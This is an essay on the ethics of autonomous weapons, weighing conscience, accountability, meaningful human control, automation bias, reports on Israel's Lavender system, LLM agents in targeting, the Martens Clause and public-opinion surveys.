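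No row reaches 100 per cent, so the critics are right that a human decision does not guarantee that a wrongful attack will be stopped. But a single soldier at the trigger would stop about 27 of every hundred wrongful attacks, and the intended victims would live. Someone who values human decisions for the chance of stopping an attack can admit that many soldiers would have fired.

On these figures, soldier (b) also seems to be the smaller part of the problem. If the army removed every soldier without a conscience, the chance that a single soldier refused would rise only from 27 to 30 per cent. If it instead kept them and trained those with a conscience to refuse half the time, the chance would rise to 45 per cent.

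A fair comparison must also count the wrongs that soldiers commit without orders. Suppose 20 of an army's 1,000 attacks are wrongfully ordered, and soldiers acting alone would stop about five of them. If soldiers also launched more than five wrongful attacks of their own, out of fear or anger, an obedient machine would do better overall. So would a machine that launched no wrongful attacks of its own and could recognise and reject even a few of the wrongful orders. Nobody knows these rates for any real army. The case for a human decision as a restraint depends on them, so Heller's evidence about fear, anger and bias matters even to people who reject his conclusion.

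The chance of a refusal may also fall as more people join the chain, because each can leave the decision to another. Heyns makes a similar point about accountability when he warns that "if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is". The figure of 61 per cent holds only if each soldier is as likely to refuse in a group of three as he would be alone.

### Answering for a killing without remorse

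Another reply to the dilemma relies on accountability instead of remorse. Soldier (b) may feel nothing, but people can question, try and punish him, which they cannot do to a machine. Watt believed that a killer's worst punishment was his own conscience, but added that for crimes against civilians this was "not good enough". He wanted the murderers to answer to other people, whatever they felt in private.

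Soldier (b) can answer for an act without feeling remorse for it. But a supporter who relies on this is now appealing to responsibility rather than conscience. Responsibility is a respectable reason for wanting people involved, but it does less to distinguish soldier (b) from the machine, because people can answer for what a machine does.

Schieman argues that existing law already provides a way to hold commanders responsible for a weapon's choices. Commanders are liable for some crimes by their subordinates that they knew about or should have known about. Lawyers call this the Yamashita standard, after a Japanese general whom the Americans executed for failing to stop his troops' atrocities in the Philippines. Schieman thinks an officer who sends out a weapon has a similar duty to understand its moral limits and keep it away from situations it cannot handle. Sparrow thought it would be unfair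 to blame a commander for the machine's choices. Schieman replies "so much the worse for fairness", since command has always been a heavy burden.

That is rather harsh on an officer who took every precaution, but it shows that someone can be made to answer for a machine's crime. In the missile case the killing is lawful, so answering for it means explaining it, not being punished. Soldier (b) can explain why he fired at this man. The officer in case (c) can explain why the machine was in the area and what it was instructed to attack, but might need its records to find out why it selected this man. The difference is real, though good records would reduce it.

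It may not make sense to hold soldier (b) responsible, either. Schieman asks whether Green's disorder made him less blameworthy, and declines to excuse him. Most people would agree, given how carefully Green planned the crime. But some philosophers doubt that people who cannot grasp moral reasons are fully to blame for ignoring them. If those philosophers are right, society can lock soldier (b) up but cannot properly blame him, which is close to what people say about machines.

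### When conscience gives the wrong answer

An army whose members all obeyed their consciences could still do terrible things. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, distinguishes a person's sincere moral principles from sympathy, by which he means any feeling for others, such as pity for someone in pain or reluctance to hurt them. The two can conflict, and when the principles are bad, it is better to act on sympathy.

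That is how Bennett reads the episode in which Huck decides to turn Jim in. Huck sets off in a canoe, feeling light and happy because he believes he is about to do right. Then Jim calls out that Huck is the only friend he has, and Huck feels sick. When two slave-hunters ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he lies to protect Jim. Huck has plenty of arguments for handing Jim over, such as the harm to Jim's owner, who never wronged Huck. He has no argument for protecting Jim, only a feeling, and he despises himself for being weak enough to give in to it.

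Bennett's second case is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi extermination camps. Himmler told a group of SS generals that most of them knew what it was to see hundreds of corpses lying together, and praised them for having "remained decent fellows". He wanted his men to keep their human feelings without breaking down, and to kill anyway, because he believed they had a duty to do so. Himmler's bad principles overrode his own sympathy, and his doctor thought that this inner conflict caused his nausea and stomach convulsions.

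This evidence of sincerity is weaker than Bennett suggests. Himmler was speaking to men whose resolve he needed to strengthen, and Bandura would have recognised his talk of duty as a way of silencing self-condemnation. But Bennett needs only some people who sincerely held terrible principles, and he is surely right that some of the churchmen who had heretics tortured did. Clarke (2020) argues in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* that a careful reading of the novel, especially its final part, does not support the lessons Bennett draws from it. This dispute about Twain's book does not affect the case of Himmler.

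A soldier (d) might reflect honestly and conclude that he has a duty to kill enemy wounded. His conscience makes him more dangerous to them than soldier (b), who would spare them because the rules require it. Yet if the requirement calls only for a conscience, then of the two, only soldier (d) meets it.

Supporters could require a sound conscience. But then their concern is getting the right answer, and opponents will ask why it matters who gets it. Supporters could instead say that they wanted sympathy all along. Some of the policemen at Józefów who asked to stop shooting called themselves weak, much as Huck did, but they acted better than the comrades who carried on. Sympathy can also mislead people. Bennett describes a sick child who clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor, and the mother would be wrong to give way. In war, soldiers usually sympathise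 most with their own comrades, and grief for a dead friend can turn into a wish for revenge.

It seems better for a soldier to have both principles and sympathy, so that each can correct the other. Principles lead him to consider people he does not care about, and sympathy may stop him when his principles are monstrous. Soldier (a) presumably has both. A machine that follows rules has something like principles but no sympathy. Bennett thinks this was roughly the condition of the theologian Jonathan Edwards, who calmly approved of eternal torment for sinners. Engineers can give a machine much better principles than Edwards had, but if they get them wrong, the machine will feel no revulsion that might stop it from acting on them.

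### Whether a machine could have a conscience

If the decider's own conscience matters, it also matters whether Heyns is right that no machine could ever have one. He calls machines "bloodless", but that word doesn't explain why they couldn't have a conscience. Haiden proposes that critics really object to the machine's lack of consciousness, which would give Heyns a reason. Haiden imagines a machine that deliberates at length about the value of life, risks its own destruction to protect people and kills only rarely. If Heyns would still object to this machine, his reason cannot be that it doesn't think, but it could be that it feels nothing.

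Haiden supports his proposal with the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, who bases respect for persons on the recognition that each has a point of view. A customer who is rude to a waiter treats him as a minor character in her story, and when she reflects on this, she should see that he is the centre of a story too. On Haiden's account, a machine with no point of view could not recognise this about anyone, so even a person it protects would be to it only an object of great importance.

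Consciousness is a better criterion than species. It would not exclude intelligent aliens who feel as people do, and it gives a reason for treating soldier (b) differently from the machine, since he at least knows from his own case what it is to have a life. But it does not separate people with a conscience from people without one, because consciousness may be necessary for a conscience but is clearly not enough. Soldier (b) is conscious, and so was Himmler. Haiden suggests that critics want someone who "has to live with their decision", but soldier (b) will live with his without distress.

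Haiden also doubts that a killing by something non-conscious must violate dignity. He compares sending a machine to kill with a newspaper sending a critic who has no feeling for music to review a pianist. The pianist could take this as an insult or be glad of a conscientious review by a widely read writer. Sending a machine may likewise express several things at once, and people have not yet settled which matters.

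Sparrow's 2007 article offers a different reason to deny that machines could be moral agents. According to Cogley's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Sparrow thinks that something is morally responsible only if people can properly blame and punish it. People could frustrate a machine's goals or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that would horrify them if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that such machines would.

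Cogley replies that blame does not have to hurt. Guilt partly serves to correct people's mistakes, by making them reconsider how they saw a situation. He thinks engineers could give a robot "machine guilt", a state that records that it did wrong and how seriously, and changes what it does in future. They might begin by training it on battlefield recordings in which people had scored each possible action as morally better or worse. If such a robot bombed soldiers who were surrendering, it could recognise the wrong, say so and change. Cogley concludes that the robot would deserve blame, at least within the kind of work it was built for.

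People may be ready to treat robots this way. Cogley describes a 2012 experiment in which a robot called Robovie, secretly controlled by the experimenters, judged a game and wrongly told each player they had lost. Many players argued with it, and 65 per cent held it at least partly accountable, while no one held a vending machine accountable. The result shows how easily people attribute responsibility, which is a reason to be careful about trusting that impulse.

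A robot that learns from blame also lacks an important ability, because a person of conscience sometimes has to ignore the blame of everyone around him. Cogley's robot responds to the criticism of "relevant personnel", who would presumably include its commanders. If they blamed it for sparing people, it would learn to spare fewer. Hugh Thompson was right to protect the villagers at My Lai, and he received death threats for it. Engineers could perhaps build a robot that ignored some criticism, but they would have to decide which, and armies probably would not buy it.

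Sparrow also noticed that a machine able to suffer enough to be punishable would matter morally for its own sake. Armies want autonomous weapons partly to keep soldiers out of danger, but using such machines would put other beings in danger instead. Cogley hopes to avoid this by building robots that cannot feel pain and can do only one kind of task, so that they would be responsible for their acts without having moral claims of their own. He adds that their makers would have a duty to check this. His model of a narrow system is AlphaGo, a program that mastered the board game Go and could do nothing else. Many systems built since are much more general, so it is less safe to assume that military robots will stay narrow.

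Cogley's robot might satisfy people who want a conscience to restrain killing, if it restrained killing well. It would not satisfy people who want someone to bear the weight of a death, because a robot that feels no pain cannot bear that weight. A robot that could bear it would be a new kind of soldier, built to kill and never given the chance to decline. People who think killing should weigh on someone have little reason to welcome such a soldier.

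Machines would also make conscience more even, which is not entirely an advantage. A thousand machines running the same software would probably all refuse an order or all obey it, like the three soldiers in the table who follow the first one's lead. If the people who scored their training examples had the morals of Huck's neighbours in Missouri, all the machines would turn Jim in.

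## How close to the death the human decision must be

People who agree that a human must decide to kill can still disagree about how close that decision must be to the death. An artillery crew fires at people it cannot see, and a mine may kill someone decades after a soldier lays it. If such remote decisions are good enough for older weapons, the officer's morning decision in case (c) may be good enough too.

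### Weapons that recognise nobody

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, argued that sending a robot to kill fails to respect the enemy's humanity. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied in the same journal, under the same title (2016), that the distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones is "illusory". Neither an artillery shell nor a robot understands what a life is worth, and an artillery crew often does not know whom it will kill. If the shell is acceptable, failing to recognise its victims is not enough to condemn a weapon. Jenkins and Purves add that if an army could permissibly send soldiers, sending machines that would kill fewer civilians is consistent with respect.

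A supporter of the human-decision requirement could condemn artillery as well, but would then be rejecting most modern warfare. Supporters usually reply instead that with older weapons a person chose the target, or at least the place. Purves and Jenkins came to accept a version of this reply. With Skerker and colleagues, they write that when a soldier fires a gun, the soldier targets the enemy and the gun does not, however far the bullet travels, whereas an officer who sends out an autonomous weapon has passed the targeting on. They compare the officer to an accountant who sends a client's financial papers to another firm when she has only let him read them. But the client would hardly object if he put her figures into a spreadsheet. The comparison works only if the weapon is more like the other firm than like the spreadsheet, which is the point in dispute.

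Sparrow's working definition helps to separate the two. He places weapons on a spectrum, with anti-personnel mines at one end and human beings at the other, and counts a weapon as autonomous if some uncertainty remains about whom it will attack and why, even when it works perfectly. A shell leaves uncertainty about whom it will kill but not about why, because it kills whoever is close enough. An officer who sends out a machine that sorts people might know everyone in the area and still not know which of them it will attack.

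The strength of the reply depends on the weapon. It is convincing for a cruise missile fired at an enemy headquarters. The attacker chose the building, had time to study it, and can expect it to be much the same when the missile arrives. She does not know who will be on duty, but she has decided to kill the people running that headquarters.

Missiles that steer themselves towards a target at the end of their flight are a harder case. The physicist Mark Gubrud discusses them in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay published by Asaro's International Committee for Robot Arms Control that gives only Gubrud's own view. He imagines improving such a missile so that it aborts when it fails to recognise its target or detects people nearby. That would probably save lives, but the machine would in effect be deciding whether to kill. This is a problem for a rule that machines must never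 make such decisions. It is less of a problem for the human-decision requirement, which forbids killing anyone without a human decision but does not forbid a machine from holding back.

Firing a barrage at a grid square, typically a square kilometre on a military map, is like shelling a wood where an enemy company has camped, since the commander knows roughly who is there but does not pick out individuals. The barrage may even be worse than using the machine. Skerker and colleagues point out that Nagel objected to indiscriminate weapons because using them disregards people's choices, such as becoming combatants. Shells hit everyone in the square, whereas a sophisticated machine could attack only the people who are armed.

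A minelayer chooses where a mine goes but not when it will go off, and can't know who will trigger it or whether the war will be over by then. Careful placement reduces some of this uncertainty. Sparrow notes in his rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), that an army can use anti-personnel mines to defend a fixed position, in a marked area fenced off from civilians. Anyone who enters has then probably ignored a fence, but the minelayer still can't know whether that person is a soldier, a deserter or a child.

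A weapon that searches an area for hours is like the barrage in some ways and the mine in others. Suppose, with invented figures, that the barrage covers one square kilometre for five minutes and the weapon searches 100 square kilometres for six hours. Area multiplied by time is then 7,200 times greater for the weapon. This measure is crude, since six hours over an empty sea may bring fewer unforeseen changes than five minutes over a market. But it shows why "someone chose the place" becomes a weaker answer as the area and time increase, since a road used by enemy lorries at dawn may be used by refugees at noon.

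The ICRAC essay rejects even narrow limits of this kind. It holds that a commander cannot accept responsibility in advance for violence in circumstances nobody can fully anticipate, even if the weapon is restricted to a certain area and period, and calls the attempt "a mere pretense of responsibility". Taken literally, this would rule out the barrage too, because no commander fully anticipates where people will be standing. Gubrud himself makes an exception for guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles and shells, since people are too slow to do it. He would allow them only to defend a place where people are, under constant supervision, and switched on only when there is warning of an attack. The exception is sensible, but it implies that a person can responsibly authorise a machine's later actions if the conditions are narrow enough.

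### What the law on mines is about

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 singles out anti-personnel mines because of their lasting harm to civilians. It bans charges that the victim sets off but not those that a soldier detonates himself, which could suggest that killing requires a human decision. But it also leaves out mines designed for vehicles, which kill people without anyone deciding on it at the time. If states had objected to killing without a human decision, they would have had the same reason to ban both. The preamble cites the distinction between civilians and combatants and the ban on unnecessary suffering. It also mentions the public conscience, but as the source of the demand for a ban, not as a human quality that mines lack. On this reading, it matters that a soldier controls the detonator because he can see who is coming.

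An earlier agreement, revised in 1996, allowed long-lasting anti-personnel mines in areas that soldiers had marked and fenced and continued to monitor. The 1997 treaty has no such exception. Heyns gives the likely reason when he says that someone might use a mine lawfully in a particular case, but the risk of abuse is so high that the law should ban mines anyway. Fences can fall down, and armies can retreat from the areas they were monitoring. This is a good argument for a total ban and could apply to autonomous weapons too, but it concerns what armies will do with a weapon and does not show that each use is wrong.

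In the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, states even more clearly treated a weapon's ability to find its own target as a reason to permit it. Most cluster munitions scatter small bombs, or bomblets, over a wide area, and many of these do not explode until someone disturbs them. As the ICRAC essay explains, the treaty exempts weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target object, and can destroy or deactivate itself. Gubrud sees a problem here, because a broad definition of autonomous weapons would cover such a bomblet, and the treaty's reasoning would favour making it more sophisticated.

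### Deliberation somewhere in the loop

Heyns avoids most of the comparison objection because he does not ask for a human decision every time force is released. He asks instead for meaningful human control, a standard that the British organisation Article 36 first proposed for each individual attack. For Heyns, this means that the weapon remains a tool that supports human decisions and does not replace them. People need not have full control, or even more control than the machine. He gives great weight to how close the decision is to the death in place and time, but he sets no maximum distance or delay.

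Heyns gives the example of an enemy commander who is inside a building with some civilians and with computers that hold his organisation's plans. The law might permit an army to flatten the building. Suppose the army could instead send in a weapon that finds and attacks only the commander, sparing the civilians and the computers. Heyns thinks people could have meaningful control over this weapon, because a human identified the man, the space is confined and the weapon strikes soon after its release. He adds that there may even be a duty to use weapons that are under meaningful human control and target people properly.

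By the same standard, the cruise missile and the barrage are acceptable, but the unattended mine is not. A weapon that searches for hours is a borderline case. Heyns insists that people have the power to override the machine, but that power is real only if events move slowly enough for them to use it. An officer who watches the weapon's camera and can stop each attack seems to have this power, but she loses it if the link fails for the last four hours.

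Someone watching at the time, with the power to override the weapon, could supply the full picture that a programmer lacks. But she may let an attack go ahead because she has considered it and agrees, or because she was looking at another screen, and the weapon would behave the same way in both cases. Military writers call a person who must approve each attack "in the loop" and a person who can only intervene "on the loop". Schwarz and Renic warn that the second arrangement, often presented as a compromise, is no panacea. The ICRAC essay notes that people supervising air-defence systems have often failed to stop them in time, with deadly results in several incidents.

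Heyns also worries about control over war as a whole. Each attack might look acceptable on its own while people get used to deferring to machines, until nobody is really deciding how wars are fought. So even if a weapon passes his test in a single case, he would ask how easily armies could misuse it before permitting it. This makes his position stricter than the building example suggests, but the extra strictness depends on a prediction, as it does with mines.

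### Approval without judgement

A human decision can come moments before a death and still involve very little thought. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call on an Israeli military system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza told him that Lavender used machine learning to rate how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects.

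According to these officers, the army relied on the list after checking a sample and finding that the system was right about 90 per cent of the time. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that he added nothing except a stamp of approval. They also said commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a single junior militant.

The army disputed this account, saying it did not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

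Outsiders cannot easily settle this disagreement. The officers were anonymous and described their own parts of a large organisation, while the army had an interest in defending itself. The accounts also differ less about the written procedure than about how people followed it. Even when an army requires an independent examination, a tired officer with a long list can spend only 20 seconds on it.

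If the officers are right, one person spending 20 seconds on each name could get through all 37,000 in about 206 hours. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants, and checking that they were men would have taken very few of them off it. Yet people approved the targets and dropped the bombs, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, and these killings would satisfy the human-decision requirement as most supporters state it.

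Laboratory work suggests that haste is only part of the problem. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while students without it noticed 97 per cent. Some also followed the aid's advice when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias.

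Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied a question closer to this one in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). They briefly showed people images, asked them to tell enemies from civilians, and had them decide in a simulation whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, which the participants did not know. When it disagreed, they usually changed their minds, and their decisions became considerably worse. This effect is striking because the advice was random, although the images were hard to judge and some deference to a second opinion was reasonable.

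How much people defer to a machine also depends on how much they know about artificial intelligence. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a human or a machine. People with the least experience of artificial intelligence tended to distrust the machine. Those who knew a little were the most prone to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Training may therefore help, but a short course could increase over-reliance.

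Nobody could die in any of these experiments, and most participants were civilians with no professional responsibility for the outcome. A trained officer might take more care, but might also have stronger reasons to defer, such as a commander who wants more targets. According to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, thinks the real risks have less to do with killer drones than with generals who trust their dashboards too much.

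### When a machine decides what the human sees

An officer who resists automation bias can still judge only what is on the screen. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that this will become a serious problem as armies adopt agents based on large language models. Such an agent takes a goal in ordinary language, breaks it into steps, uses other software and sensors to carry them out, and checks whether it has succeeded. Davidovic is mainly concerned with data fusion, which combines reports from drones, radar, intercepted messages and patrols into one picture.

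In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander tells the agent that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent searches all the sensor data, finds that three cameras picked up a little blue matching the hostage's clothing, and gives a probable answer. Older software could not do this unless someone had programmed the goal in advance. But the agent also decides which sensors to trust, whether to look further and when to ask a human. It breaks the commander's instruction into smaller goals, and its memory of earlier missions affects how it interprets the next one. Davidovic concludes that the features that make these agents useful also move the important judgements away from people.

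Davidovic's modest minimum is that human judgement must be part of the explanation of why this target was struck and not another. A final approval may not meet it. She compares the officer who approves a strike with a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer told her about his gun but left out a video that gave him an alibi. The police officer's choice of what to tell her explains the mistake. In such cases, Davidovic writes, a human sign-off is "little more than window-dressing".

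The comparison is persuasive about where mistakes come from, but it proves less than Davidovic needs. Commanders have always relied on staff who decide what to pass on, and few people conclude that commanders therefore decide nothing. The police officer is also human, so a human judgement still explains the charge. With the agent, there may be no person who made the selection, and questioning the agent may not reveal the real reason for its choice. Some people would add human supervisors, but Davidovic replies that no one could follow so many steps in real time. The supervisors would need another machine, and would end up judging whether the agent was working properly instead of whether to attack.

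Davidovic's argument is conceptual and does not draw on an experiment of her own. She says it is unclear how far armies have gone with such uses, but she quotes the American military's strategy of January 2026, which calls for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". She thinks a ban on agents for data fusion would be unrealistic. She wants governments to stop relying on human judgement where it can have no real effect, test the systems much more thoroughly, and limit how far a human judgement may be from the outcome.

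This affects even soldier (a), who studied her screen and asked herself whether the killing was right. If an agent had left out a report that the man was on his way to surrender, she would have considered the question just as carefully and still reached the wrong answer.

### Early decisions and hurried approvals

An early decision can fulfil Asaro's duty to deliberate if the person knows enough about the attack, as with the missile, the barrage and the weapon in Heyns's building. The decision to lay the mine does not fulfil it, and the decision to start the long search stops fulfilling it once the officer's knowledge is out of date. A 20-second approval comes much closer to the death but also falls short, because Asaro wants the person to have time and adequate information. Such an approval is enough only for someone who thinks authority just requires the right official to sign.

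When the concern is dignity, how close the human decision must be to the death depends on the argument. *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published by The Strategy Bridge, says that people who act on a machine's output respect those affected to the extent that they still make the decision. By that measure, an officer who decides in advance to attack a known commander shows him more respect than one who approves a stranger's name because of a score. A hurried human approval does little to answer the objection that a machine treats people as data.

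The argument from conscience is the hardest to satisfy. Someone who decides early can judge the attack as a whole and carry the burden of it afterwards, but will not be watching when the attack happens. Someone who approves a list of names in haste has a conscience but barely uses it, with 20 seconds for each name and a reason to move on to the next. That is enough for the contract that Skerker and colleagues describe, but for little else. Neither arrangement protects what Leveringhaus and Heyns value most, the chance that a person will look at the target and spare him. Protecting that chance would take someone who is watching at the time, sees more than the machine has selected, and can stop the attack without having to justify the delay. Artillery crews have never had such a person, so anyone who makes this a condition of lawful killing would have to treat artillery barrages as unlawful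 too.

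## What the public and governments accept

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons can also argue from public opinion, without choosing between the arguments from authority, dignity and conscience. They say that most people already think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill, and that the law of war gives that belief legal weight.

### The Martens Clause

Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer, proposed the Martens Clause at the Hague peace conference of 1899, when delegates could not agree how to treat civilians who fought an occupying army. Under the modern version, in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, people in situations that no treaty covers remain protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The clause protects combatants as well as civilians, so it could apply to the man in the field.

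Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons argue that the Martens Clause must cover these weapons because no treaty deals with them specifically. The clause forbids ways of fighting that offend the public conscience, and supporters cite opinion polls to show that letting machines decide to kill does offend it. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka describe this use of polls.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens clause alone can forbid anything. The International Court of Justice considered the main positions in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Russia argued that later treaties had completed the law and made the clause redundant. Britain accepted that a weapon is not lawful merely because no treaty bans it, but said that anyone who calls it unlawful must point to a rule of customary law. Judge Shahabuddeen, who dissented, thought the clause had legal force of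 its own. The court called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology. Yet it did not use the clause to ban nuclear weapons, and it could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them when its survival was at stake.

This precedent is discouraging for anyone who thinks the clause already bans autonomous weapons, since people had protested against nuclear weapons for decades. Britain's reading seems the easiest to defend. It leaves the clause the smaller role of giving states a reason to write a new treaty, as they did for anti-personnel mines.

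Even that role requires a way to find out what the public conscience is. *How to Engage the Public* (2015) interprets the clause as giving the public a say about new military technology, but warns that the design of many surveys can bias the answers.

### What people tell pollsters

The figures that campaigners cite most come from a poll that Ipsos conducted for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In late 2018, Ipsos surveyed 18,795 adults online in 26 countries. It told them that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that, unlike current drones, could select and attack targets "without human intervention", and asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reports that 61 per cent were opposed, 22 per cent in favour and the rest unsure. Opposition was strongest in Turkey,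 at 78 per cent. In India, 50 per cent were in favour and 37 per cent opposed.

Two years later Ipsos put the same question to 20,505 adults in 28 countries. *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports that 61 per cent were again opposed.

Ipsos also asked opponents what concerned them, and let them choose several answers. In 2018, 66 per cent said these weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", 54 per cent said the weapons would be unaccountable, and 45 per cent worried about technical failures. The first answer is close to the human-decision requirement, and the people who chose it made up about 40 per cent of everyone surveyed. But opponents chose an average of about two answers, so many who chose the first had other worries too. Ipsos did not ask whether opponents would still object to a machine that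 made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

Opinion in some countries also changed a lot in less than two years. Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019) compares the 2018 results with an Ipsos survey from January 2017. Opposition rose by 24 percentage points in China and 21 in Turkey, and fell by 10 in Russia. Some of this change may not be real, because Ipsos had altered the question slightly and its samples in these three countries were wealthier and better connected than the general population. If the change was real, many people's opposition was probably not based on a settled principle.

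An earlier American survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter found 55 per cent opposed and let people explain their views in their own words. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* describes an analysis of 500 of these comments. The most common was that machines cannot judge a situation as well as humans can. Others mentioned accountability, empathy or machine error, and many simply found the idea frightening or repulsive. The article tentatively treats the comments as evidence of conscience. That fits the ones about empathy, but someone who doubts a machine's judgement may only expect it to hit the wrong people.

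### When people must choose between weapons

Michael Horowitz doubted that much could be learned from a general question. In an experiment published in 2016 that built on Carpenter's survey, he gave Americans scenarios that varied in how useful autonomous weapons were compared with the alternatives. Opposition fell substantially when autonomous weapons offered a military advantage that other weapons did not.

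In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience*, Carpenter (2016) objected that Horowitz had left out moral concerns and unwanted side effects, and so had led people to think only about usefulness. In her view, he had measured when people will depart from their moral starting point, not the public conscience itself. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, Horowitz (2016) welcomed the exchange and called her original survey "path-breaking".

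Carpenter is right that a scenario listing only benefits will bias the answers, though a question that mentions no benefits biases them the other way. But people can hold a principle and still depart from it in some cases. Most people who think lying is wrong would lie to save a life, and an experiment that found how many lives must be at stake before they would lie would measure how strongly they hold the principle.

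In June 2022, Rosendorf and his co-authors asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations operation against the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village, where civilians might be mistaken for insurgents. He can use a drone whose human pilot decides what to hit, or one whose computer program decides. Respondents received different information about the risk of error, then chose between the two drones.

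With no information about risk, 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone. The later figures in this table are approximations calculated from that 7 per cent and the odds ratios that Rosendorf and colleagues report.

| What people learned about the risk of misidentifying civilians | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| The risk is equal | About 13% |
| The risk is modestly higher with the human pilot | About 60% |
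| The risk is much higher with the human pilot | About 65% |

Of all the survey questions, the one in the second row is closest to the missile case, because the two drones perform equally well. Nearly nine in ten people still chose the human pilot, which is the best evidence that the public holds something like a principle. But the question doesn't measure how strong that preference is, since someone who only slightly preferred the pilot had to give the same answer as someone who would never let a machine kill.

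The third row shows that many people had only a slight preference for a human decision. Almost half of the sample switched to the machine when it was modestly more accurate. These people seem to prefer a human decision only if it leads to few or no additional civilian deaths.

About a third chose the human pilot even when he was much more likely to hit civilians. Increasing the machine's advantage persuaded hardly anyone else, and the small difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Either an absolute objection or disbelief in the figures could explain these answers.

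Disbelief is likely, because people expect machines to do badly. A separate group of 300 Americans, who were given no figures, guessed on average that the autonomous drone had a 55 per cent risk of misidentifying its target and the piloted drone 37 per cent. Someone who expects this will oppose autonomous weapons in an opinion poll even without a principle about who should decide. But people who guessed that the risks were about equal also tended to prefer the pilot, as in the main experiment.

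Rosendorf and colleagues tested two other explanations. Telling people that officers would answer for unlawful deaths did not make them more willing to use the machine. Concern for dignity was associated with choosing the pilot, but the measure of dignity included agreement that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans, which is almost the same as preferring the pilot. When the machine was even modestly more accurate, people mostly set this concern aside. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a drone with a human pilot and by one controlled by a computer program, although 41 per cent thought it less ethical for the program to kill.

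Some of the written answers sound like statements of principle. One person said that killing "needs to be done by human hands", and another wanted someone who could make "the moral choice not to fire", which is what Leveringhaus values in a soldier. Few people seem to have used the word "dignity" unprompted.

Accuracy also affects opinion outside the United States. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk affected people in much the same way in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

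### Nine countries in 2026

The largest recent academic study, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), covers military uses of artificial intelligence in general. For the study, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States, in January 2026. Respondents rated six uses from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

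That last use was the least popular in every country, but Britain was the only one where the average rating fell just on the disapproving side of the scale, at 3.89. These results look very different from the earlier polls, in which 61 per cent were opposed. Opinion may have softened as drones became familiar from the war in Ukraine, but the questions also differ. A system that defends its own side by destroying "enemy units" sounds less alarming than a weapon that selects targets by itself, and people who read that phrase may not picture anyone dying.

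Jungherr and colleagues also measured principled opposition by asking people whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control and whether autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable. Those who agreed were no less supportive of the six uses overall, but were less supportive of the fully autonomous lethal one. One would expect this if people hold the principle sincerely, since someone who thinks only a human may decide to kill has no reason to object to software that reads satellite images. The researchers had not planned this second analysis, so it deserves a little less confidence.

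A belief that artificial intelligence (AI) benefits society was about four times as strong a predictor of people's views on the autonomous lethal system. Whether AI helps the economy has no obvious bearing on whether a machine may decide to kill someone, so much of what people say about these weapons may reflect how they feel about AI as a whole. Unexpectedly, people who saw more social and economic risks in AI were slightly more willing to accept its military uses, perhaps because they expected their country's enemies to have military AI.

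Together, the experiments suggest that most people have a real but weak preference for a human decision. The large majorities in opinion polls reflect both this preference and an expectation that machines will make more mistakes than humans. That expectation would disappear if people came to trust the machines.

### How governments voted

In October 2026 the First Committee of the United Nations General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that 163 states voted for it and five against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

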